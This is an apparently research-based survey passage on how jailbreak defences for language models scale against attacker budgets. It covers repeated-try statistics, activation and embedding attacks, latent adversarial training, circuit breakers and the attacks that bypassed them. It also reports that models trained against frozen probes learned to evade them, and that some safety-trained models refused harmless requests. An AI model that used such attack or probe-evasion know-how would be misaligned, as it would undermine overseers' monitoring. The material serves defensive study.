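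The judge can create a false minimum too. If a judge wrongly marks one safe reply in 1,000 as harmful, the measured success rate after 1,000 tries will be 63% even against a model that never fails. Biroli labelled 500 replies by hand and found that only 14% of those the more lenient judge marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Among the 20 hardest requests, nearly all of the lenient judge's successes were false. The exponential decline on the smaller Qwen model began after about 100 tries with the lenient judge, but lay beyond the experiment's 10,000 tries with the stricter one.

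Biroli's barrier heights are also hard to compare between models. The main experiments varied each request by adding random noise to its input embeddings, at a strength chosen separately for each model so that the typical request succeeded on about 1% to 5% of tries. Some adjustment is necessary because the scale of the embeddings differs greatly between model families, but it also pushes the models' average barriers closer together. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the noise strength moved the average barrier from 6.8 to 3.2, a roughly 40-fold difference in p. The heights therefore describe a model under one particular attack. All the models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

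### Tries that are not different

All these formulas assume that each try is a new draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their experiment broke this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to give its most likely reply, so the 100 tries were one try repeated. They recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. After they corrected the setting, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main experiments. A low ratio doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a filter that blocks every try returns the same refusal each time.

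Zhang and colleagues also show that the share of single tries a defence blocks is a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated tries. On one model, a defence that blocked 99.8% of individual tries let the attacker succeed on 12 of 100 requests within 100 tries. Another blocked only 95.6% but let the attacker succeed on just 10. If every request had the same chance p of being broken on each try, the expected numbers would have been about 18 and 99. The second defence did much better than expected because its failures were concentrated in a few requests, which the attacker could break repeatedly.

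A probe that reads only the input will normally give an identical prompt the same score every time, so resending the prompt doesn't help the attacker get past it. Rewording the prompt changes the activations and therefore the score. If the probe also reads the reply, the score can change even when the prompt stays the same, because the model samples a new reply on each try.

Tries are also not independent when an attacker learns from failures, because p then rises from one try to the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method. The agent that attacked Beam learned in this way, so a forecast that assumes independent tries would probably understate what it could achieve with a larger budget.

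### Rare failures across a whole service

A developer also has to consider tries by many users. If a service receives a million harmful requests and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

The researchers estimated the chance that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even if none had yet appeared. From the ten highest chances, they extrapolated the highest chance among many more queries. In the misuse tests, they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

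Jones and colleagues look at the easiest requests, which determine how soon anything gets through. The studies of repeated tries look at the hardest, which determine how long an attacker needs to break everything in a benchmark. A developer who wants to prevent even one serious failure should therefore worry most about the easiest requests.

The easiest requests also matter most to a defender who wants to hold the attack success rate at 2%. When the number of tries, N, is small, the success rate is roughly N times the average chance that a single try succeeds, and the easiest requests contribute most of that average. In the invented example with chances of 10% and 0.01%, making the hard half completely safe would barely change the success rate over the first ten tries. The dispute about power laws concerns the far end of the curve, where attacks have already succeeded on most requests. It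 matters for predicting whether a determined attacker will eventually get one particular answer, but much less for a target of 2%.

### What it costs to lower the chance

The studies of repeated tries vary the attacker's budget against finished models. The defence-cost exponent also depends on how p responds to defence spending D. If a defence lowers every request's chance of success in proportion to D^(−s), the number of tries needed for any fixed success rate grows as D^s, so the defence-cost exponent m is 1/s. For example, if doubling D halves p, the attacker's and defender's budgets grow in proportion.

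Defence costs could also grow much more slowly than this. If several detectors missed different attacks, combining them might divide p by ten for each additional unit of spending. One more unit would then offset a tenfold increase in tries, so defence cost would grow with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, more slowly than any power law. But if some attacks look harmless to every detector, p can't fall below the share of tries that use them. With a floor of 0.1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 693 tries, however much more the defender spends on the same detectors.

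These relations hold only if the defence lowers the chance of success by about the same factor for every request. The circuit-breaker results suggest that real defences may not do this. A defence that makes hard requests harder and leaves easy ones unchanged would have a high exponent for a target of 2% and a lower one for a target of 90%. Biroli's model has a related trade-off. For a given average barrier, a wider spread between requests makes attacks more likely to succeed with a few tries but less likely to succeed with many.

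A developer who runs a hosted service can also raise the price of each try.

### Limits on attempts

Limits on requests and account bans don't change p, but they make each try more expensive. Suppose that a try costs c, a new account costs a, and the provider closes an account after L harmful tries. The average price of a try is then:

price = c + a/L

Suppose a try costs $0.01, an account costs $5, and each account is banned after ten tries. The ban raises the cost per try from $0.01 to $0.51. If p is 0.1%, the 693 tries needed for even odds cost about $350 instead of $7, and the attacker has to open 70 accounts. The ban raises the attacker's costs as much as dividing p by 51 would.

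However, such a ban multiplies the attacker's costs by a constant. An attacker with ten times the money can still make ten times as many tries, so the ban raises the attacker's costs at every level of defence spending without changing the slope or the exponent m. For bans to help more as budgets grow, the provider would have to either make new accounts progressively harder to get or recognise when many accounts belong to the same attacker.

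The formula for repeated tries also applies to harmless users, who can be banned by mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering the monitor at least once. Banning after a single flag would therefore remove many of the service's most active users. If the provider waits for five flags, the chance that this user loses the account falls to about 0.4%. An attacker whose tries trigger the monitor half the time would reach five flags after ten tries on average.

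This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a chemist or security researcher whose ordinary work resembles misuse would collect flags much faster. A provider may have to review such accounts by hand and should count that work as a defence cost. For a model with downloadable parameters, the attacker controls the machine and can try as many times as the hardware allows.

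## Attacks that change a model's activations directly

A language model converts each token into a vector, a fixed list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding layer. An attacker limited to text can therefore choose only among the vectors in that table, typically 50,000 to 130,000 of them. An attacker who can write to the activations is not restricted to those vectors and can adjust the numbers gradually by following the gradient, instead of swapping one token for another.

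An attack found this way is hard to turn back into text. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), a single optimised vector worked as an attack but lost its effect when real tokens replaced it, usually because the replacement moved the input too far for the attack to work. Someone who finds such a vector on a downloaded model therefore can't simply convert it into a prompt for a hosted one.

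### Who can write to activations

Besides people who run open-weight models themselves, some attackers on hosted systems have partial access to activations, through images or retrieved documents.

Many models that accept images use an encoder to turn each image into vectors, which they insert among the vectors for the text. An attacker who controls only the image is limited to vectors that the encoder can produce from some image, but these can be enough for an attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes harmless-looking images whose vectors lie close to those of an unrelated or harmful concept. Some of these images led models to behave unsafely when combined with ordinary prompts.

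Retrieval systems look up documents to help a model answer. According to *ArcAligner* (2026), the standard method pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt, so whoever wrote them has only text access. To shorten the prompt, "soft compression" replaces the passages with a smaller number of vectors. In *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, these vectors replace the embeddings of placeholder tokens. The system in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) computes the vectors once per document and stores them until they are needed to answer a user's question. A document's author can still influence these vectors only through the text, but anyone who can alter the stored copies can write directly to the model's input.

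### One vector, a hundred tokens

Fort (2023) proposed the first scaling law for attacks on activations. The later conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), covers eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, including five from the Pythia family. The attacker tried to make the model continue a random context with a random sequence of tokens.

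The attack adds a list of numbers to the activations of the first *a* tokens, immediately after the embedding layer. It then computes how changing each added number would affect the probability the model assigns to each target token, and adjusts the numbers to make the target more likely. Fort repeated this for up to 300 steps, without changing the model's parameters or limiting the size of the added numbers.

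Success was the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly. It fell as targets grew longer, and Fort recorded the length t_max at which it reached 50%. On Pythia-1.4B, changing the activations of one token gave a t_max of 124 tokens. Changing two gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910. The relation is close to a straight line:

t_max = κ · a

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens controlled per attacked token, about 119 in this series. The relation also held when Fort let the attacker change only a fraction of each vector, or required one set of changes to work on several contexts at once. Changing half the numbers in each vector gave about half the control, and requiring the changes to work on two contexts halved the target length for each.

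The attacked token doesn't need to be near the output. On Pythia-70M, putting up to about 100 tokens of unrelated text between them made no visible difference to the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, one attacked token still controlled about eight output tokens.

### Attack resistance

To compare models, Fort converts both sides into bits. A vector with d numbers, each stored in p bits, gives the attacker d · p bits to set. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits. Attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker must control for each output bit:

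χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

Pythia-70M uses 512 activation values per token at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Its multiplier is 24.2 output tokens, and each output token takes about 15.6 bits, so the attacker controls about 378 output bits. The resistance is 8,192 / 378, or about 21.7 activation bits per output bit.

| Model | Numbers per token | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
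| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3 billion) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Within the Pythia family, resistance stays between 15 and 25, with no steady trend, as the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Resistance varies more across families. Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B and a similar number of parameters, but three times the resistance. Something other than size must explain the difference, but Fort did not investigate what.

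Fort also attacked Pythia-70M through text, replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. The average across the tests was about eight input tokens per output token, a multiplier of 0.12. One token's activations therefore gave about 200 times as much control as one token of text.

Per bit, though, text was the more efficient route, with a resistance of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort finds this plausible because models learn from tokens and never see arbitrary vectors in training. Another possible reason is that the model doesn't use all 16 bits of each number. If only about six of them affected the output, the two resistances would be equal. Activations still give the attacker an advantage because each position offers about 525 times as many bits as a token.

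Finding text attacks also took far more computation than finding activation attacks. Fort's method tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, so forcing one output token took nearly 600,000 trials, while the activation attack needed at most 300 gradient steps to control 24 output tokens. A method such as GCG would need fewer trials and might also find better text attacks than searching one position at a time. The 200-fold gap is therefore a rough figure for one small model.

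### The dimension argument

Fort explains the straight line by a mismatch between the sizes of the input and output. A CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns one of ten labels. An attacker can adjust so many inputs, and has so little output to control, that they can nearly always get the label they want. It is hard to make the output larger than the input in image experiments, but a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^t possible continuations of t tokens, so Fort could vary the sizes of both. If the attacker needs a fixed number of input bits per output bit, the longest continuation they can force must grow in proportion to the number of attacked tokens.

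The number of possible inputs limits how much output an attacker can control. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^a different strings of *a* tokens, so a text attacker who controls *a* tokens can't force every possible continuation longer than *a* tokens. For activation attacks on Pythia-70M, the limit is about 525 output tokens per vector, which corresponds to a resistance of 1. All of Fort's successful attacks stayed well below this limit.

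If the argument is right, the multiplier κ should grow in proportion to the width d, the number of activations per token, as models get larger. Width grows much more slowly than parameter count. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B, parameter count grew 40-fold, width fivefold and κ 4.3-fold. An attacker who changes activations therefore gets somewhat more control per token in a larger model, whereas larger models were sometimes harder to attack through text.

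*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the dimension argument by shrinking the same images to several resolutions. At higher resolutions, an attacker needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Forcing a specific wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this gap narrowed as resolution rose.

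However, their data violated an assumption behind many proofs that such attacks are inevitable, which is that each class of images is spread widely through the space of possible images. Real classes were confined to a share of that space that shrank exponentially with resolution, so a robust classifier might exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or the design of neural networks is the main cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's later work on CIFAR-10 also suggests that input dimension doesn't determine robustness on its own, because some networks were much more robust than others with the same 3,072 inputs.

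### Later measurements on newer models

Researchers have since run a very similar experiment to study text compression. They place a new vector in front of a text and optimise it until an unchanged model reproduces that text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that one vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy.

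Models can guess part of a book without the vector, so the tests with random words are closer to Fort's. Kuratov and colleagues counted how many more tokens a model predicted correctly with the vector than without it. The last column shows the resistances that Fort's formula gives for these counts, with 16 bits per number.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Extra tokens correct | Implied resistance |
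|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 61 | 12.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 77 | 13.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 144 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 295 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 457 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 623 | 6.2 |

Resistance again changes little with size within each family, but the newer Llama models have less than half the resistance of Pythia. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use its input vectors more fully. They also report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses its vector more fully than the 3-billion one, but they treat the two as equally wide. The difference nearly disappears when calculated with the widths that *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) lists for these models.

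Control also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens of a book from one vector and 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, an average of 448 per vector.

Sastre and Rosá measured how long the optimisation takes for passages of about 213 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took 708 steps on average, roughly two minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and the model reproduced all 20 passages exactly. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only one of the 20, although most runs used the full 3,000 steps. The learning rate was higher for the larger model, so size may not explain the whole difference. Still, I see no evidence in these experiments that a larger model is harder to control this way.

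Fort (and, separately, Kuratov and colleagues) scored each token as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones correctly. In real use, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make the rest wrong. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors with 99.1% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 0.4% of the text when the model continued from its own output, because the errors fell on the first two tokens. They then lengthened the target one token at a time and required a perfect result at every stage. This gave exact control of 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B and 430 for Pythia-1.4B, again with text from books.

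Kuratov and colleagues had reached only 160 tokens of book text on Pythia-1.4B, so the result depends heavily on how well the attacker optimises. Tarasov and colleagues also changed how the search moved through the vector space, which raised the number of exactly reproduced tokens on SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957. Measured resistance is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

Their experiments with shortened models are also evidence that the number of tokens a vector can control doesn't depend only on its width. They cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it, leaving the width of its vectors unchanged. One vector controlled 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 774 in the full model, so control evidently also depends on how much the rest of the network can do with the vector.

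An attacker who specifies every output token already has the text, so this kind of control matters more for making a model issue a particular command than for extracting dangerous knowledge. The optimised vectors also damaged the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues found that the vectors cut accuracy on a standard knowledge test to nearly zero, while a random vector in the same position did little harm. Token counts don't measure how hard it is to make a model comply with a harmful request and still answer competently.

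### What a defender could change

Fort's law describes only the attacker's side. The attacker's budget is the number of activation vectors they control, and the amount of text they can dictate grows in proportion to it. To stop an attacker with ten times as many vectors from dictating more text, the defender would need to raise resistance tenfold. Fort expects adversarial training to change resistance but did not train any defence or measure the resources one would need, so the law gives no exponent for how those resources grow with the attacker's budget. Choosing a larger model of the same family doesn't raise resistance.

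The attacks also had no size limit, and a system that accepts vectors from outside could easily reject abnormally large ones. But *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that even subtle changes to activations can undo a model's safety training. *CLEAR* (2026) tested size-limited attacks at three depths in the network. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, they succeeded 47%, 35% and 22% of the time. With a defence that switches on extra safety components when the activations indicate risk, the rates were 0%, 7.1% and 18.4%, so the benefit varied greatly with depth. Estimating how the resources this defence needs grow with attack size would require repeating the test with larger attacks and more resources for the defence.

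A retrieval system can also remove attackers' access to activations by inserting documents as text instead of stored vectors. Suppose one stored vector replaces 16 tokens of text. By Fort's figures for Pythia-70M, an attacker who alters the vector controls about 24 output tokens, while one who rewrites the 16 tokens controls about two. Using text would therefore cut the attacker's control roughly twelvefold, but the documents would take up 16 times as many positions in the prompt, and the developer would pay for the extra computation on every request that uses them.

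## Training that changes a model's internal representations

Every developer can change a model's activations directly, which few attackers can do. During training, a developer can therefore run the same easy search that an attacker with this access would run, looking for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and then teach the model to behave well despite it. Other methods skip the search and directly retrain the activations that lead to harmful answers. Both approaches can take far less computation than adversarial training on text. They may only reduce the computation needed for today's level of protection, or they may also slow its growth as attackers' budgets increase.

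### Why the search is cheaper

A gradient step rarely lands exactly on a real token, so a text attack such as GCG has to test many candidates at each iteration, while an attack on embeddings or activations can take the gradient step directly.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation used by its two new methods, CAT and CAPO, with that used by R2D2, an earlier method that trains a chatbot on GCG strings. To make one attacked example, R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients. CAT and CAPO alter the embeddings in ten steps, using ten passes in each direction, so they need about 128 times fewer passes per example.

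Over the whole of training, R2D2 took 299 times as many passes as CAPO, partly because its search takes more computation and partly because it processed more examples. By the study's own counts, R2D2 processed 512,000 examples and CAPO about 23,000, a factor of about 22. R2D2 also took about 13 times as many passes per example, a difference that would have been larger if it didn't reuse its strings for several updates.

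### Latent adversarial training step by step

CAT and CAPO alter the embeddings. Latent adversarial training usually alters activations deeper inside, where a model represents more abstract features of the text. The version in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, uses harmful requests x, each with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer h. Let f be the part of the model that turns the request into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. The loss L is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. Training then has two nested parts:

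inner search: δ* = the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), h), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

outer update: min_θ Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

For each batch of requests, the developer does the following:

1. Run the requests through the model and start with a small change δ to the activations.
2. Use gradients to adjust δ so that the harmful answer becomes more likely. Whenever δ grows larger than ε, shrink it back to that size.
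3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights θ so that the harmless answer becomes more likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations too, so that the model stays useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers at once, but only at the token positions of the request. They set a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer and chose these limits by trial and error.

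Unlike this version, an earlier one that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* needs no examples of the harmful answer, because its inner search only makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible. It was meant to protect against failures that the developer hasn't thought of, and it improved robustness to hidden triggers and new types of attack in image, language-understanding and text-generation tasks. Casper and colleagues also found that robustness training sometimes made a model more vulnerable to new failures. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions, the one without harmful examples did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

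### Savings and protection

Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent attacks with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older gradient attack on text. The last attack in the table adds many examples of compliance to a GCG string.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both internal attacks |
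|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The combined training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the trained model manually, using ordinary prompts.

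On Llama 2 7B, the combined training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes. The saving in GPU hours, which are closer to what a developer pays for, was only about 36-fold. The pass count doesn't account for how many passes can run in parallel, which probably explains much of the difference.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that training on embeddings protected models against text attacks. On the chatbot Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after training with R2D2 and 10% after training with CAT. After training with CAPO, none of three text attacks succeeded against the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. But the researchers tested only 40 requests, so each attack's true success rate could be as high as 7%. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the models trained with CAT.

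Protection against embedding attacks and protection against GCG rose together, with a correlation of 0.99, but the reported significance level implies that this correlation rests on only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the link. In a simplified transformer, allowing larger changes to the embeddings during training gives a tighter limit on the damage text attacks can do.

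But a gap in the training data can let a text attack succeed with almost no effort. The harmful requests in training were nearly all commands, such as "Tell me how to build a bomb". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, like the one trained with R2D2, tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests when phrased politely. The R2D2 model even refused "Tell me a story". An attacker can therefore rephrase a command as a polite question without using gradients, and more search around the same commands during training may not close the gap.

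### What cheaper search could do to the exponent

If internal search divides the cost of every stage of training by the same factor, it changes the level of the curve relating the defender's and attacker's budgets but not its slope. At the illustrative slope of 0.8 for adversarial training on text, a 36-fold saving would offset an 18-fold increase in the attacker's budget, and a 299-fold saving would offset a 96-fold increase. After that increase, the defender's cost would be back to its level before the saving and would still rise faster than the attacker's budget.

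The slope would improve if the saving in compute grew as the model became more robust, which it plausibly might. By the end of their training on text, Howe and colleagues had to give GCG eight times as many steps as at the start. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps throughout. In a separate test, a single step gave similar robustness, though the model lost slightly more usefulness. If a short internal search keeps finding useful attacks as training continues, each round needs about the same compute, while rounds of text-based training need increasingly more.

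However, to resist stronger attacks, a developer may have to allow larger changes to the activations, which would make the model less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of a Gemma model with different settings, including size limits from 0.00125 to 0.3 relative to a typical embedding. The results ranged from a robust model that was no longer useful to one slightly less robust than an ordinary model. If defence cost is what it takes to keep attack success low without losing usefulness, it could rise very steeply at some point as attacks get stronger, even if the search takes little compute.

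Speeding up the search can also reduce computation only so far. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step inner search accounts for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, so eliminating the search entirely would still leave about a third of the total. The paper's method searches on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and trains only a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights. Together these changes reduced computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with some loss of robustness. The correction had to cover a stretch of tokens at the end of the text, because when it covered only the last token, information from the other attacked tokens still reached the output.

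Defence may have a better scaling exponent when the attacker's budget is counted in tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on attack strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. If training cost rose in proportion to string length, defence cost would grow with the square root of the attacker's token budget, an exponent of one half. But an attacker can also spend more computation on a string of the same length, and this result doesn't establish the defence cost in that case.

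### Circuit breakers

Circuit-breaker training doesn't require a search for attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrain the model so that the internal states that produce harmful text no longer arise. They reason that there are too many possible attacks to train on, but that all of them have to lead the model into those states.

The method compares the activations of the original model, r, with those of the retrained model, r′. It uses one set of harmful texts, s, and one set of ordinary texts, u, whose activations should stay the same:

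L = c_s · max(0, cos(r(s), r′(s))) + c_u · ‖r(u) − r′(u)‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, and stops once they are perpendicular to it. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. At step t of T, the first term has weight c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and the second has weight c_u = α · t/2T, so training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights.

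For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful texts and kept only the answers, because examples that included the requests might have triggered refusal instead of the internal states the training was meant to change. The retrained model needs no extra computation per request.

The table shows the success rates they reported on HarmBench.

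| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on a standard conversation test barely changed. A Mistral model trained with R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, which succeeded 7.8% of the time. But PAIR succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, which supports the case for training on internal states instead of particular attacks.

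### Later tests with stronger attacks

About a month after the low success rates for embedding attacks were published, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, changed how the attack took its steps and started it from a sentence instead of a row of x's. These changes required no extra compute and raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. When Schwinn and Geisler also generated 20 answers over the course of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate was 100% on both models.

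The first increase shows that the original attack was badly tuned. The second also reflects a larger attacker budget. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% attack success on ordinary models too, so we can't tell from these rates whether circuit breakers slowed the attack. They describe the attack as unrealistic for closed models and use it mainly to check claims of very high robustness.

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues optimised a single series of embeddings that they could add to any request. It worked on 95% of the harmful test requests they gave the circuit-breaker model. They suggest that the series changed the activations enough that the retrained model no longer treated them as harmful.

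Text attacks also did better with more tries. The random variations that Hughes and colleagues used against the circuit-breaker Llama model also worked on Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. Zou and colleagues had reported 0% success on Cygnet for every attack except the one on embeddings. Hughes and colleagues reached 67% after adjusting the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation.

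Circuit breakers had more mixed results in a newer test, reported in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026). One of the attacks, PEZ, optimises embeddings and replaces them with the nearest real tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers reduced its success rate from 57.1% to 22.2%. Against an attack that could use any embeddings, they reduced the success rate only from 95.3% to 93.7% on Gemma, but from 93.8% to 65.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The defence therefore still makes text attacks harder, but how much depends on the model and the attack.

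Easley and Farquhar also propose a replacement, AdLIRA, which trains the model to represent a harmful instruction as if it were harmless. Training alternates between the first third of the network, which learns new ways of representing harmful instructions that get past the defence, and the middle third, which learns to neutralise them. On Gemma, this cut the success rate of PEZ to 1.5% and that of the embedding attack to 49.2%. They also varied the share of each embedding that the attacker controlled, from 1/32 to all of it. AdLIRA stopped more attacks when the attacker had full control than the other defences did when the attacker controlled only 1/32. However, Easley and Farquhar designed both the defence and the embedding attack, so an attack tailored to AdLIRA may do better.

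### Training against probes

A probe usually only monitors a model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment that used the probe's score as the training signal, with no examples of good answers to harmful requests. A model trained this way could learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour, which would leave the developer with a harmful model and a probe that can no longer monitor it.

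The experiment started with two models that complied with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B from which the team had removed the ability to refuse. In each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote answers and the probes scored the activations of every token, with z above zero meaning harmful. The loss for each token was:

Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k)

The first term reaches zero once every probe's score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

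The team compared a single linear probe with a non-linear probe made of 16 parts. The non-linear probe transforms the activations, then draws 16 boundaries, and it flags a token if any part flags it. The team either kept the probes frozen throughout or trained them further on the model's latest activations after every step.

The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers to 40 test requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are not attack success rates.

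| Training | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefilling | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Frozen 16-part probe | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Updated 16-part probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero while the model remained harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted to the safe side of the probes' original boundary. Updated probes followed the shift, and the linear probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees during training. A developer using this method therefore has to keep refitting the probe, or the training will mostly teach the model to evade it.

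The advantage of the 16-part probe is less certain. When the team replaced the probes with new ones after each step, the Llama model trained with the linear probe resisted prefilling better than the one trained with the 16-part probe, with a score of 0.16 compared with 0.27. On Mistral, varying the number of parts from 1 to 64 made little difference to the trade-off between harmfulness and usefulness.

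GCG was also a weak test. Without any attack, the untrained models scored 0.73 and 0.76, so an attacker would have done better asking directly than adding a GCG string. The team tested GCG at one budget, 10^17 FLOPs, and did not adapt either attack to the probe training.

The loss of general ability was small, partly because the team chose the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its original score. For the 16-part probe on Llama, knowledge and maths scores rose slightly, while the score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The models refused at most 6% of harmless requests, but they rarely refused harmful ones openly either. The method removes harmful content more reliably than it produces a sensible reply. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken or empty.

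New linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training, as measured by the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. For the updated linear and 16-part probes, this chance was 0.90 and 0.87 on Llama, compared with 0.89 before training. On Mistral, it was 0.87 and 0.85, compared with 0.88. A developer can therefore still monitor the retrained model, but needs to train a new probe.

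The protection is fragile if the attacker has access to the model's parameters. Fine-tuning the Llama model trained with the updated 16-part probe on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83 after only 75 training steps. The original Llama model, with its standard safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data included harmful conversations, all the models became harmful.

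### Telling a lower level from a better slope

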